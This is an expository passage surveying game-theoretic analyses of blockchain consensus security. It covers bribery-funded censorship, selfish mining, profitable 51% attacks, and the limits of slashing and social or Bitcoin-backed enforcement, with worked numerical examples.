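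If no validator is honest, the freeze is permanent. *Better Safe than Sorry*, by Sridhar and colleagues, describes a way to recover, but it needs an honest majority among the validators that remain after the community has removed enough attackers. A block counts as bookmarked after one waiting period and as confirmed after another, so every honest validator's bookmarked chain contains everything that any client has confirmed. After the attackers are removed, the remaining validators vote on their bookmarked chains and restart from the part that a majority supports.

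### How much can the adversary censor?

An adversary can censor transactions indefinitely if it can pay for this out of its regular income, whereas freezing the chain is a single attack. Avarikioti and colleagues calculate how much censorship that income can pay for. Let V be the total fees of the transactions that could go into a block, c the fees of those the adversary wants to leave out, and ρ the adversary's share of the signatures on the certificate.

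1. Leaving out c coins of fees costs each of the q signers c/q.
2. There are (1 − ρ)q rational signers, and each wants a bribe larger than its loss. The bribes therefore add up to more than (1 − ρ)c.
3. The adversary's own signers earn ρ(V − c) from the smaller block.
4. The adversary can pay the bribes from this income only if (1 − ρ)c < ρ(V − c), which simplifies to c < ρV.

Any censorship beyond that costs the adversary one coin of its own budget for every extra coin of fees it blocks. With f = 33 and q = 67, ρ is at most 33/67, so the adversary can keep out just under 49.3% of the fees at every height. If 67 coins in fees are waiting and it blocks 30 of them, each signer earns 37/67 ≈ 0.55 coins instead of 1. The 34 rational signers need a bribe of a little over 15.2 coins in total, which the adversary can pay from the 18.2 coins its own 33 signers earn. If it blocks 33 coins, its signers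 earn about 16.75, the same amount the rational signers lose, so it has nothing left to make the bribe attractive.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes that certificates include the adversary's signatures. The 67 rational validators are enough for a quorum by themselves. If they left out the adversary's signatures, the adversary would earn nothing and would have to pay for all censorship from its own budget.

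Even so, a limit on the total does little for an individual user. An ordinary payment carries so little of a block's fees that the adversary can exclude it from every block and still profit. A transaction is sure to get in only if its fee is at least f/(f + 1) of all the other waiting fees combined, plus about twice whatever the adversary spends from its own budget at that height. With f = 33, that fraction is 97%. Avarikioti and colleagues therefore promise full safety but promise liveness only to transactions above this threshold. If a fee always exceeds the threshold by δ coins, an adversary with a budget of B coins can exclude the transaction from at most 2B/δ blocks. For a budget of 900 coins, exceeding the threshold by 1 coin limits the delay to 1,800 blocks, or three hours at six seconds per block, and exceeding it by 10 coins limits the delay to 18 minutes.

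CoBRA protects ordinary payments better because its honest proposers will include them as soon as the bribes run out. Without honest proposers, every signer would accept a large enough bribe.

Paying all signers equally at least makes censorship more expensive, because if only the proposer earned the fees, any signer would accept even the smallest bribe not to sign. Stopping the chain is still cheap. The 33 Byzantine validators can stay silent and bribe one rational validator to do the same for slightly more than its share of the fees. The adversary earns nothing while the chain is stopped, so it cannot keep funding the bribes from current income, but the paper gives no limit on how long the delay can last.

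### How long may a client sleep?

So far the committee has been fixed, and a client can stay offline for any length of time. If committees change, old validators eventually withdraw their stake and then have nothing to lose by signing a false history.

Avarikioti and colleagues divide time into epochs, each with its own committee. Before a committee hands over, it signs the last block of its epoch, and its stake stays slashable for another u epochs. Every client remembers which committee was in charge at the last block it confirmed. When it wakes up, it starts from that committee and checks each handover in turn. Safety holds however long the client has slept, and liveness holds if its last confirmed block is at most u epochs old.

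Longer sleep is dangerous. Suppose an epoch is one day and u = 21. A client confirms a block on day 100 and goes offline. On day 122, the stake of day 100's committee is no longer slashable. An adversary with one coin to spend offers each of the committee's 67 rational members 1/134 of a coin, half a coin in total, to sign a different last block for day 100. This block appoints a new committee whose keys all belong to the adversary, who then uses them to write a false history of days 101 to 122. When the client wakes up, the honest full node sends it the real history and the adversary's full node sends it the false one. Both histories have a complete set of valid signatures, so the client cannot confirm either.

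They prove that this limit is exact whenever a committee can choose its successor. No protocol in their model can be safe, keep working for clients that are always online, and also guarantee that a client that has slept for longer than the limit will catch up. The proof compares the attack with a second scenario in which the two histories swap roles. The client receives identical messages in both scenarios, so any history it chose would be wrong in one scenario. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that attackers somehow obtain old keys. In this proof, the keys' owners sell their signatures for any positive amount.

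Ouroboros Genesis, a proof-of-stake protocol, avoids the limit because its honest validators erase their old keys, but a rational validator has no reason to erase keys it might sell. In deployed chains, a client that has been offline too long must get a recent checkpoint from a source it trusts.

### Has honesty disappeared or moved?

ByRa removes the need for honest validators, but it assumes that dozens of profit-seeking strangers will never collude. The title of the first version, *Achieving State Machine Replication without Honesty Assumptions* (McMenamin, Daza and Pontecorvi, 2020), overstates the result. The later title is more accurate because it refers only to doing without honest players.

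Existential honesty moves the honesty assumption to clients and full nodes. For clients, this is an improvement because honest behaviour is mostly in their interest. A merchant that skips the wait risks losing its goods, and passing on the certificate for X protects its payment, because no rule-following client that has seen X will confirm a conflicting history.

Unlike a validator, a full node earns no reward and has no stake to lose, but the model needs only one honest full node. This assumption is weaker than requiring one honest validator that stores and serves certificates, because such a validator could play the same role. Full nodes do not register anywhere, so an adversary that wants to corrupt them all has no list to work from. A large exchange might run a full node for its own protection, but the proof also requires that every client can reach the honest full node. An attacker that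 controls a shop's internet connection could let the shop see only the attacker's full nodes, and the shop would then confirm whatever they sent.

The protection also requires the delay bound Δ to hold at all times. If a certificate takes longer than 2Δ to travel from one merchant to another, the two may confirm conflicting blocks, and a fork becomes profitable again. CoBRA's fallback for this case relies on honest validators, and Avarikioti and colleagues leave open what weaker guarantee could hold under unpredictable delays without them.

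## What if the attacker also wants a profit?

The protocols described so far assume that Byzantine validators will accept any loss to do damage. A profit-seeking attacker can also direct many nodes at once and make them do anything, but attacks only when it is profitable. Bitcoin's designer had already assumed this kind of attacker.

### Nakamoto's greedy miner

Nakamoto considers a greedy miner with more computing power than all the honest miners together. It could use that power to take back its own payments or to mine new coins. Nakamoto expects it to mine new coins, because it would earn more of them than everyone else combined by following the rules, while fraud would undermine the value of the coins it already owns.

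This argument compares two incomes without estimating either. It also assumes that the miner holds its wealth in the coin it would damage. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, describe a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker's reward comes from outside the system. For example, an attacker that has bet on a falling price gains from the damage that was supposed to deter it. Nakamoto also does not consider whether a miner with less than half the computing power could earn more by breaking the rules.

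### Gaining by hiding blocks

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, show that it could. Bitcoin miners extend the longest chain they know, and if two branches are equally long, they extend the one they heard of first. A group of miners, called a pool, can exploit this by selfish mining:

1. When the pool finds a block, it keeps the block secret and mines on top of it. Everyone else goes on extending the public chain.
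2. If the others find a block before the pool finds its second, the pool publishes its own at once. Two equally long branches now compete. The pool extends its own branch, and so does the fraction γ of the other miners who heard of the pool's block first.
3. If the pool gets two or more blocks ahead, it stays ahead in secret and publishes one block for each block the others find. When its lead shrinks to one, it publishes everything. Its branch is longer, so all miners adopt it and the others' recent blocks drop out of the chain.
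4. If the public chain gets ahead, the pool adopts it and starts again.

The pool loses some blocks in step 2, but the others can waste proportionally more work. With a share α of the computing power, the pool ends up with more than its share of the blocks if

α > (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ).

| Other miners who extend the pool's block in a tie (γ) | Smallest pool that gains | Share of blocks for a pool with 30% of the power |
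|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 27.3% |
| Half | 25% | 32.7% |
| All | Any size | 38.1% |

Eyal and Sirer expect rational miners to join a pool above the threshold because it pays better, until the pool has a majority. They propose that miners choose at random between equally long branches. This sets γ to one half, which protects against pools with less than a quarter of the mining power.

The table shows shares of the chain, not income per day. Take a pool with 35% of the power and γ = 0. Out of every 100 blocks that all miners find, about 25 drop out of the chain, and the pool keeps about 28, compared with 35 if it mined honestly. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks, and the pool comes out ahead only after an adjustment makes mining easier because the chain has slowed. It then earns 36.7 blocks in the time honest mining would have earned it 35. The pool loses about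 200 blocks' worth of rewards before the first adjustment and gains about 33 in each two-week period afterwards, so it breaks even after about 15 weeks. *On profitability of selfish mining* (2018) therefore treats the strategy as an attack on the difficulty adjustment.

### An adversary with known preferences

Knowing what an attacker wants can also help the designer of a voting protocol. *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (Groce, Katz and colleagues, 2012) studies a synchronous network in which one adversary controls up to t of the n nodes and the rest are honest. The nodes must agree on 0 or 1. The adversary ranks three outcomes: the honest nodes agree on 0, they agree on 1, or they disagree. A protocol is secure if at least one of the adversary's best strategies does no harm.

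In the classical model, no protocol can guarantee validity once at least half the nodes are corrupt (t ≥ n/2), even if every node receives the same messages. Suppose half the nodes start with 0 and half with 1, and one of these halves is corrupt but follows the protocol. Validity requires the honest nodes to output their own starting value, but nobody can tell from the messages which half is honest.

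Now suppose the designer knows that the adversary likes disagreement best, then 1, then 0. Groce and colleagues use a protocol in which every node broadcasts its starting value over a channel that delivers the same message to everyone. If all the values match, the nodes output that value. Otherwise they output 0.

The adversary cannot cause disagreement. If all honest nodes start with 1, a corrupted node could broadcast 0, but that would produce the result the adversary likes least. If the honest nodes all start with 0, the result is 0 whatever the adversary does. If they start with different values, validity allows either result. The protocol therefore works with 99 corrupted nodes out of 100.

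The special channel is not essential. The nodes can use detectable broadcast, in which either the broadcast succeeds or all honest nodes abort together, and output the adversary's least favourite value after an abort. The limits for a committee of 100 depend on how much the designer knows, assuming nobody has distributed signing keys in advance:

| What the designer knows | Corrupted nodes tolerated when all nodes have a starting value | Corrupted nodes tolerated when one sender distributes a value |
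|---|---|---|
| The adversary's full ranking | 99 | 99 |
| Only that disagreement is its favourite | 33 | 33 |
| Only that disagreement is its least favourite | 49 | 99 |

With only the knowledge in the second row, the designer does no better than the classical limit. The gain in the first row also disappears if the ranking is wrong. If the adversary in the example prefers 0 to 1, a single corrupted node can broadcast 0 and overrule 99 honest nodes that all started with 1. On a blockchain, 0 might mean rejecting a block, and anyone who wanted to censor that block would prefer 0.

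An attacker's preferences can also make a protocol faster. Yamashita and Yasunaga (2023) consider a timid adversary, which wants to attack but prefers to go undetected. Their broadcast protocol works as long as at least one node is uncorrupted. It finishes in five rounds against a timid adversary, compared with up to t + 5 against an unrestricted one.

### A game between designer and attacker

Groce and colleagues found that rational security can fail when protocols are combined. If a consensus protocol uses several broadcasts, the adversary may accept a bad result in one of them to get a better result overall. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) introduced a framework in which the designer can replace an idealised component with a standard secure implementation without noticeably helping the attacker.

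The designer moves first by publishing a protocol, and the attacker replies with a program that attacks it and may corrupt any number of nodes.

To score the attack, Garay and colleagues imagine a trusted party that does the protocol's job perfectly but also obeys certain harmful orders, such as "reveal this input" or "fork the ledger". Each order has a value to the attacker, and the attack is worth the total value of the orders needed to reproduce its effects. If several sets of orders would work, the one with the lowest total value counts. The attacker's profit is this value minus its costs, such as the cost of corrupting nodes.

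A protocol is attack-payoff secure if no attack on it earns noticeably more than the attacker could earn if a trusted party replaced the protocol and refused all harmful orders. If no such protocol exists, the designer can look for an attack-payoff optimal one, which keeps the attacker's highest payoff as low as any protocol can.

For example, suppose 100 parties want to compute something from their private inputs, and corrupting a party costs 10 coins. Garay and colleagues give a protocol that protects privacy against any corrupted minority and stays correct against a corrupted majority. Breaking privacy takes at least 50 corrupted parties, so the protocol is attack-payoff secure if the private information is worth less than 500 coins. Classical proofs assume that most parties are honest, but here an honest majority follows from the cost of corruption and the value of the information. The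 result requires the attacker to choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts.

In a two-party protocol, an attacker who corrupts one party for 10 coins to get information worth 30 can profit, and for some tasks no protocol prevents this. If a false result is also worth 30 coins, the best protocol randomly chooses which party gets the output first. The attacker then succeeds half the time and earns at most 30/2 − 10 = 5 coins on average.

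### Why might Bitcoin miners follow the rules?

Badertscher, Garay and colleagues (2018), in *But Why Does It Work?*, apply the framework to Bitcoin. They ask why miners don't form a majority and attack. In their basic model, the attacker's utility is

(block reward × exchange rate × expected blocks in the permanent chain) − (cost per attempt × expected attempts),

where an attempt is one try at solving the puzzle that creates a block. The exchange rate converts coins into the currency in which miners pay for electricity. The designer's utility is the same sum for the honest miners, minus a penalty for forks so large that any noticeable chance of one outweighs all their income.

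The paper also calls a protocol strongly attack-payoff secure if the attacker's best choice is to mine by the rules and publish every block immediately. The attacker may still deliver its own messages first and delay everyone else's, so it wins any ties. A protocol is incentive compatible if, in addition, the honest miners' best choice is to follow it when the attacker behaves this way.

Badertscher and colleagues prove that Bitcoin without transaction fees is strongly attack-payoff secure, however large the attacking coalition. Every mining attempt has the same chance of finding a block, and an attacker that publishes its blocks at once and wins all ties loses none of them, so no other strategy can get more blocks into the chain per attempt.

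Whether Bitcoin is incentive compatible depends on the cost of mining and the value of the reward. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds once in 1,000 tries, so a block costs $1,000 on average. If the reward is worth less than that, honest miners do better by stopping, so Bitcoin is not incentive compatible. With ten miners, the theorem guarantees incentive compatibility when the reward exceeds $10,000, but only against alternatives that still produce valid Bitcoin blocks. Badertscher and colleagues leave open most of the range between $1,000 and $10,000.

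Selfish mining does not contradict the result, because it becomes profitable only after the mining difficulty adjusts, and the model keeps the difficulty fixed. Before the adjustment, the 35% pool in the earlier example earned 28 blocks instead of 35.

The result also depends on fees. It holds if there are always enough transactions to fill every block up to the maximum total fee. But if the only paying transaction reaches just one miner, that miner has an incentive to keep it secret, and a majority coalition may fork the chain to collect a fee that someone else has earned. Badertscher and colleagues suggest fixing the total fees per block, so that no block is more profitable to steal than another.

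### Adding the double-spend

In the 2018 model, the attacker earns nothing from spending coins twice, although that profit is the most obvious reason to fork a payment system. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas (2021) add a payoff for forking in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* and find that the attacker still has no reason to fork as long as mining is profitable.

The model puts no limit on how long the attacker can mine, so for any attack, some longer period of honest mining earns more. If a fork brings in $5 million and honest mining earns $1,000 an hour, 5,000 extra hours of mining make up the difference. This holds even if the attacker has to pay for its equipment, because it can mine long enough to recover that cost too. Yet attackers do fork chains, as in the three attacks on Ethereum Classic in August 2020.

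Badertscher, Lu and Zikas therefore assume limited horizons, meaning that block rewards lose value over time until mining no longer pays. An attack then beats every honest strategy if

V > H − M + E,

where V is the gain from forking, H the most the attacker could earn by honest mining, M its mining profit during the attack, and E the cost of its equipment. The paper prints E with a minus sign, which would make expensive equipment a reason to attack, but the utility function implies a plus.

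The prices in this example are invented. Honest miners run 1,000 machines. An attacker can rent a machine for $1 an hour, but it earns only $0.90 an hour in block rewards, so renting machines to mine honestly loses money and H is zero. The attacker buys no machines, so E is zero too. An exchange pays out for coins after ten hours.

The attacker sells coins to the exchange, rents 1,100 machines and secretly builds a longer branch that leaves out the sale. Ignoring luck, it pays $11,000 in rent and collects blocks worth $9,900, so M is −$1,100. The attacker keeps the exchange's money and gets its coins back, so the fork is profitable if the coins were worth more than $1,100.

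Nakamoto's warning about the attacker's own wealth changes the profit calculation. If news of the fork halves the coin's price, the blocks are worth only $4,950, and the coins recovered through the double-spend are worth only half their original sale price.

| Value of the coins spent twice | Profit if the price holds | Profit if the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$100 | −$5,550 |
| $5,000 | $3,900 | −$3,550 |
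| $20,000 | $18,900 | $3,950 |

If the coin's price stays stable, a double-spend of more than $1,100 is more profitable than honest mining. The threshold rises to $12,100 if the price halves. Nakamoto's argument that honest mining is more profitable therefore holds only for small double-spends.

How long the attacker plans to stay also matters. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas calculate profits using Ethereum Classic's figures from February 2021 and a price of $3,000 per machine. An attacker that stays for one week loses money by forking with bought machines and does much better by renting them. Over 40 weeks, buying is far more profitable, because the attacker keeps earning from the machines after recovering their price.

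### Waiting until the attack costs too much

A recipient can defend against this attack by waiting longer before treating a payment as final. In the example with a stable price, the attacker loses $110 for every hour of the fork. If the exchange waited 46 hours instead of ten, the attack would cost $5,060, and a $5,000 double-spend would be unprofitable.

Badertscher, Lu and Zikas prove a general version that covers any attack on the chain's consistency. A profit-seeking attacker will spend only a limited amount on holding a majority, and the chain becomes consistent again within a limited time after the attacker loses that majority. Bitcoin is therefore attack-payoff secure if the waiting period is longer than any fork such an attacker would pay for, even if the attacker could outmine everyone else.

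The proof assumes limited horizons. If each rented machine earned $1.10 an hour instead of $0.90, the attacker would profit from every extra hour of mining, and a longer wait would not deter it. The designer must also estimate V, much as TRAP's designer must estimate G. V covers everything the attacker can sell at the same time, so an exchange that looks only at its own $5,000 payment may not wait long enough if the attacker is also selling coins to nine others.

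### One owner or many partners?

Treating a coalition as a single attacker means the analyst only has to maximise its total payoff. This is realistic when one company owns the machines, and cautious otherwise, since real partners may fail to cooperate.

Treating the coalition as a single attacker also hides the weakness that TRAP exploits. In the earlier example, TRAP offered a traitor 5,280 coins to expose a fork by 34 nodes. If one attacker owns all 34, that reward comes from the deposits of its other 33 nodes, so it gains nothing by exposing the fork and goes ahead with it. A designer who considered only this attacker would see no point in paying traitors, although the payment works when the two rational nodes have different owners.

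The simplification can also make a protocol look safer than it is. If an attack loses money for a single owner, a coalition can't share the proceeds in a way that leaves every member better off, but nodes can do damage without any deal. In the committee game, each of the seven rational members saves 5 coins by not checking a block, and an invalid block costs them 350 coins in total. A single owner of all seven would pay for one check, but seven separate owners may each leave it to the others.

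Rational Protocol Design assumes that every node outside the attacker's control follows the protocol, so it doesn't account for this failure. It also treats the cost of corrupting a node as given. When nodes have separate owners, each owner can negotiate that cost, and the owner of the last vote needed for a quorum can ask for more than the others.

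## Does the threat of losing stake deter an attack?

A miner who forks Bitcoin has to pay for the computing, but a validator on a proof-of-stake chain can sign a second block for free. The usual way to make a fork expensive there is slashing, which takes away the stake of a validator that signs two conflicting blocks. Without slashing, a validator that wants to double-spend can sign conflicting blocks to see whether enough others join, and it loses nothing if too few do. With slashing, the two signatures are evidence against the validator, so it has to give up its stake just to find out whether others are willing.

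In a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, Kannan and Deb argue that a fork needs validators with a third of the stake to sign twice, so with slashing an attack costs at least a third of all stake. If 100 validators have staked 1,000 coins each, that is about 34,000 coins. Without slashing, an attacker could borrow 34,000 coins, stake them, fork the chain and repay the loan three weeks later with about 98 coins of interest, at 5% a year. *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism* (Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón, 2018) contrasts the "stock" cost of losing stake with the much smaller "flow" cost of attacking a proof-of-work chain.

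The figure of 34,000 coins holds only if the penalty is enforced. According to *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024), enforcement requires evidence that identifies the culprits. Honest nodes must see this evidence before the culprits withdraw their stake, and then agree on a new state in which the stake is gone. They must do all this while the attackers hold enough votes to fork the chain.

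### Punishing attackers and nobody else

Budish and colleagues call an attack cheap if the attackers' resources are worth as much afterwards as before. They want a protocol to be "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" (EAAC), meaning that attackers lose resources and honest participants do not. Bitcoin's users could make a double-spend expensive by changing the puzzle that miners solve, but this would make every honest miner's specialised machines worthless along with the attacker's.

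The definition holds the price of coins and machines fixed, since a falling price would hurt honest holders too. It then compares what each group has invested with what it can get back. Let α_H be the recoverable share for honest participants and α_B the share for attackers. A protocol is EAAC if

α_H ≥ 1 at all times, and α_B < 1 at some time after any fork.

If 40 validators fork the chain and the protocol slashes 34 of them, α_B is 6/40 = 0.15 and α_H is 1.

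Any loss to the attackers satisfies the definition of EAAC (expensive to attack in the absence of collapse), which doesn't count what they gain from double-spending or from betting that the token's price will fall. An EAAC chain can therefore still be worth attacking if those gains exceed the stake the attackers lose.

### When honest nodes may be offline

The first theorem concerns protocols that must keep running however many honest nodes go offline, as Bitcoin does. Even if messages always arrive on time, no such protocol is EAAC against an attacker with half the resources. The attackers can use the same attack that makes it hard to protect clients that go offline. They build a rival history in private and publish it later, so that both histories have equal support. They can get transactions accepted in the private history because the protocol has to work even when half the nodes are offline.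 If the protocol punishes the attackers, it would also punish those same nodes in the case where they were honest and the other half worked in private, because the messages are the same in both cases.

A node that was online throughout might remember which history arrived late, but the model judges a history only by its messages.

Bitcoin stays consistent against attackers with less than half the computing power, so an attacker strong enough to fork it is also strong enough to escape targeted punishment. The same is true of longest-chain proof-of-stake protocols. Budish and colleagues see the theorem as justifying Ethereum's inactivity leak, which drains the stake of validators that appear to be offline, giving them a reason to stay active.

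### When messages may be late

The second theorem assumes that all honest stakeholders are online but that the network is only partially synchronous. Under these assumptions, no protocol built for the usual one-third limit is EAAC against an attacker with a third of the resources. The proof splits the honest validators in the same way as the impossibility theorem in *CoBRA*, whose proof took its last step from this one. With 34 attackers among 100 validators, the two separated halves of the honest validators accept conflicting blocks. The attackers withdraw their stake on both branches and sell it before the evidence arrives, so even a collapse in the coin's price would not hurt them.

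A larger quorum raises the limit but makes the chain easier to halt. If a protocol has to survive only 20% of validators going silent, instead of a third, an attacker needs 60% of the stake to escape this way.

An attacker can also escape the penalty when message delays have a known bound, if it can confirm its withdrawal and cash out before the slowest message arrives. Withdrawal periods therefore have to be longer than the worst delay the designer expects. According to *Optimizing Exit Queues for Proof-of-Stake Blockchains* (2024), Cosmos makes validators wait 21 days, Polkadot 28 days and Polygon about 40 hours, while Ethereum uses a queue with a minimum wait.

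### Catching the culprits before they leave

Budish and colleagues then construct PosT, a version of Tendermint that is EAAC against any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. Like CoBRA, it relies on a long delay limit Δ*. Here Δ* is the longest time honest people could need to reach one another by any means, including outside the network, and might be a week. PosT normally runs at a speed set by ordinary message delays and uses Δ* only for punishment and recovery. It requires all honest stakeholders to stay online.

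In Tendermint, evidence of misbehavior comes from the locking rule. A validator that has cast a second-stage vote for block X may not vote for a conflicting block Y unless it sees a newer certificate that justifies the change. If a second-stage certificate for X and an unjustified first-stage certificate for Y both exist, at least a third of the validators broke the rule by signing votes for both blocks.

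With only two stages of voting, attackers could avoid creating this evidence until they had withdrawn their stake. Suppose 60 of 100 validators are attackers, and seven honest validators cast second-stage votes for X. The attackers can complete the certificate for X at any time, but they wait until the committee has finalised Y and they have withdrawn their stake. They then add their 60 votes and show a merchant that X is final too.

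PosT adds a third stage, in which a validator votes for X only after seeing the complete second-stage certificate. Finalising X takes 67 third-stage votes, and at most 66 validators are attackers, so at least one honest validator already holds that certificate, which is half of the proof. For the same reason, an honest validator holds the other half, a first-stage certificate for the conflicting block. Honest validators move from one voting period, or epoch, to the next within Δ* of one another, and each half of the proof takes at most another Δ* to reach everyone. An epoch lasts longer than 2Δ*, and stake stays locked for one epoch after its owner stops voting, so the proof arrives before the stake unlocks.

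If 67 validators are attackers, they can write every certificate themselves, and honest validators may not hold any of them. Earlier work by Tas and others implies that no protocol can do better than two-thirds without becoming easier to halt.

### Agreeing on a chain without the stolen stake

Of the 60 attackers, PosT can be sure of exposing only 34, because the other 26 need not break any rule. After slashing, 66 validators remain, and the 26 attackers among them are 39%, enough to stall an ordinary vote. PosT therefore uses a broadcast protocol by Dolev and Strong, which works with any number of faulty nodes if message delays have a known bound:

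1. A leader signs a proposal for a new starting block, from which the culprits' stake is missing, and sends it to everyone.
2. After each period of Δ*, a validator considers a proposal only if it carries one more signature than the previous period required. The validator adds its own signature and passes the proposal on.
3. With up to 60 attackers, the process ends after 61 periods. A proposal that first appears in the last period carries 61 signatures, so an honest validator signed it earlier and has already sent it to everyone.
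4. All honest validators therefore know the same proposals. If there is exactly one, they adopt it. Otherwise another leader tries.

The 40 honest validators are a majority of the remaining 66, and their signatures certify the new block. That block includes everything that was final before the epoch in which the fork happened.

This proves that recovery is possible, but the process is very slow. If Δ* is a day, one attempt takes two months, and a dishonest leader can make it fail. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) gives a faster procedure, whose worst-case time grows in proportion to the number of validators instead of its square. It also undoes at most 2Δ* of history, whereas PosT has no such limit.

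### Finding accomplices without risk

Budish and colleagues assume that attackers already know how many votes they have. The textbook argument for slashing is that rational validators could never learn this, because they would lose their stake by looking for accomplices. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows that validators can look for accomplices without losing any stake.

The result depends on the monopoly threshold, which is the smallest share of voting power that always lets a coalition finalise any two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the chain on every branch it finalises. In a committee of 100 with a quorum of 67, a coalition of 67 has this power because it needs nobody else's signature.

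Validators can find out whether enough others would join an attack before they sign any conflicting blocks. Each can publicly state that it will join if enough others do, and a smart contract can count the statements. If the count is still below the monopoly threshold at a set deadline, nobody attacks, and the usual slashing rule does not apply because nobody has signed conflicting blocks. If the count reaches the threshold, the evidence appears only when the coalition can already keep it out of the chain. A penalty takes effect only if validators finalise a block containing the penalty transaction, and the coalition can leave that transaction out until its members have withdrawn their stake.

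Nothing forces members to keep their word, but no member gains by breaking it. Chung and Liu-Zhang give each rational validator a gain ε if the attack succeeds, and subtract its stake if it is slashed or fails to withdraw. They prove that joining is an ex post Nash equilibrium, which means no rational validator can do better by changing its own strategy, however many others are rational. With 70 rational validators, each with 1,000 coins at stake and 1 coin to gain, joining earns 1 coin and staying out earns nothing. Their combined gain of 70 coins is far less than the 34,000 that the attack was supposed to cost. With only 60 rational validators, there is no attack, and each gets zero whether or not it joins.

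This shows that an attack can be stable, but not that it will happen. Everyone staying honest is also an equilibrium, because a validator gains nothing by signing up alone.

### Paying informers

A protocol could pay validators to report double-signers, much as TRAP pays traitors before a block becomes final. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme, an attacking coalition counters this by having each member put up a deposit, separate from its stake, that it loses if any member is slashed. A member then gains nothing by reporting the others if its deposit is at least as large as all the rewards it could collect for doing so.

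The formula also implies that larger rewards make the attack more expensive. If the protocol pays 10 coins for exposing a validator, each member of a committee of 100 needs a deposit of 99 × 10 = 990 coins. If it pays out the culprit's whole stake of 1,000 coins, each member needs a deposit of 99,000 coins, almost as much as the entire committee has staked.

Punishing validators for signing up does not solve the problem either. In another version, members enrol from accounts that nobody can link to their validators, so any rule that punishes suspected members might also punish honest validators.

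### How free of risk is the attack?

The guarantee holds only if every validator is either rational or an honest one who never signs up. A Byzantine validator, or a defender posing as a conspirator, could enrol and then refuse to help. If 60 real conspirators and seven infiltrators reach the threshold of 67, the 60 may sign both blocks without enough votes to finalise either block on their own, and the theorem no longer protects their stake. Required deposits make this sabotage more expensive, but an infiltrator who wants to protect the chain may accept the loss.

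Chung and Liu-Zhang also assume that the coalition's transactions go through in time, that signing up and locking money are free, and that the attack does not lower the coin's price. They describe the construction as idealised and do not claim that slashing is useless, since it still gives honest operators a reason to avoid careless mistakes, such as running the same key on two machines.

Their result does not contradict the two-thirds theorem, because a coalition of 67 in the committee of 100 is just outside the range the theorem covers. The two papers also assume different ways of carrying out the punishment. PosT's validators agree on a new starting block outside the normal voting, while Chung and Liu-Zhang study penalties that must pass through ordinary blocks. Even a smaller coalition may be able to obstruct these penalties. Dong, Tse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bitcoin Staking*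 that attackers with more than a third of the votes can censor the evidence against them.

| Attackers among 100 validators | Can they fork the chain? | Can the protocol punish them? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 | No | There is no fork to punish |
| 34 to 66 | Yes, if they can split the honest votes | With a recovery procedure like PosT's, if delays are bounded and honest stakeholders are online |
| 67 or more | Yes, without any honest vote | Not if they block the evidence until they have withdrawn |

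*Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) calls a validator slashable if everyone can identify it as a culprit before it withdraws, but the chain still has to resume before it can take the validator's stake.

### Enforcers the attackers do not control

In the last row of the table, punishment has to come from outside the committee. Algorithmic slashing applies a fixed rule to evidence, whereas social slashing relies on people, such as users, exchanges and honest validators, to switch to a new version of the chain that omits the culprits' stake. The attackers' votes do not count in this switch, because each user chooses which software to run. Kannan and Deb argue that a credible threat of social slashing deters attackers as well as an automatic rule does.

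The threat of losing stake works best against double-signing, because a newcomer can check the two signatures and confirm that the punishment was fair. When validators are punished for censorship, a newcomer cannot tell whether they were guilty or their accusers were lying.

The community also has to agree on which branch to keep. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) argues that it will keep the earlier branch if that one appeared clearly before the other. If both appear almost at once, nobody can tell which came first. The attackers' stake must also still be locked on the branch that survives, so a 21-day withdrawal period gives the community at most 21 days to organise.

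Another solution is to keep the stake on a different chain. In the system that Dong and colleagues describe, validators lock bitcoins on Bitcoin and vote on a separate proof-of-stake chain. They add a round of signatures in which anyone who signs two blocks at the same height reveals their private key. Others can then use that key to destroy the signer's bitcoins. If the chain forks, at least a third of the validators lose their stake, even if every validator is corrupt. A version of the system secures the Babylon chain with more than 58,000 bitcoins, worth about $4 billion.

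Bitcoin's miners, whom the coalition does not control, now enforce the penalty. The guarantee depends on Bitcoin being secure and, for now, on at least one honest member of a committee that makes sure slashed coins go to an address nobody can spend from.

### Will a falling price stop them?

Many chains avoid slashing because it could punish honest mistakes, and rely instead on the assumption that validators would not destroy the value of their own coins. Kannan and Deb consider this weak because everyone bears the loss, while only the attackers share the gain. Suppose there is no slashing, 100 validators own 1,000 coins each, and a fork needs 34 of them. A successful fork makes the coins worthless, and joining it brings a validator a private gain worth 1 coin.

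| Others who attack | Value if the validator refuses | Value if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exactly 33 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 34 or more | 0 | 1 |

Kannan and Deb's comparison omits the middle row, in which the validator's choice decides whether the fork succeeds. In that case, the falling price is a strong deterrent. It also strongly deters a single owner of 34 validators, who would lose 34,000 coins, but only weakly deters a group with more members than the attack needs. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's game, adding a price crash would break up a coalition of exactly 67, but with 70 rational validators, no single member could prevent the crash by refusing to take part.

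The price may also not fall. According to Budish and colleagues, the evidence that double-spends crash a coin's price is weak. If the stake is a coin from another system, there is little reason for its price to fall. Kannan and Deb give the example of EigenLayer, a service that lets owners of staked ether use the same stake to secure other systems. A fork of a small chain secured this way would hardly affect the price of ether.

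### Paying the victims

Burning slashed coins hurts attackers but does not help the merchant who lost goods. Deb and colleagues propose using the coins as insurance. STAKESURE divides time into epochs, each long enough for people to agree on which of two branches came first:

1. In each epoch, exchanges and other users bid for cover that applies two epochs later. By then, nobody can reverse the purchase.
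2. Validators receive the premiums and set aside a fraction γ of their stake to back the cover. The total cover cannot exceed γ/3 of all stake, because a fork may expose only a third of it.
3. If validators sign conflicting blocks, the fraction γ of their stake compensates the insured users, and the protocol burns the rest.

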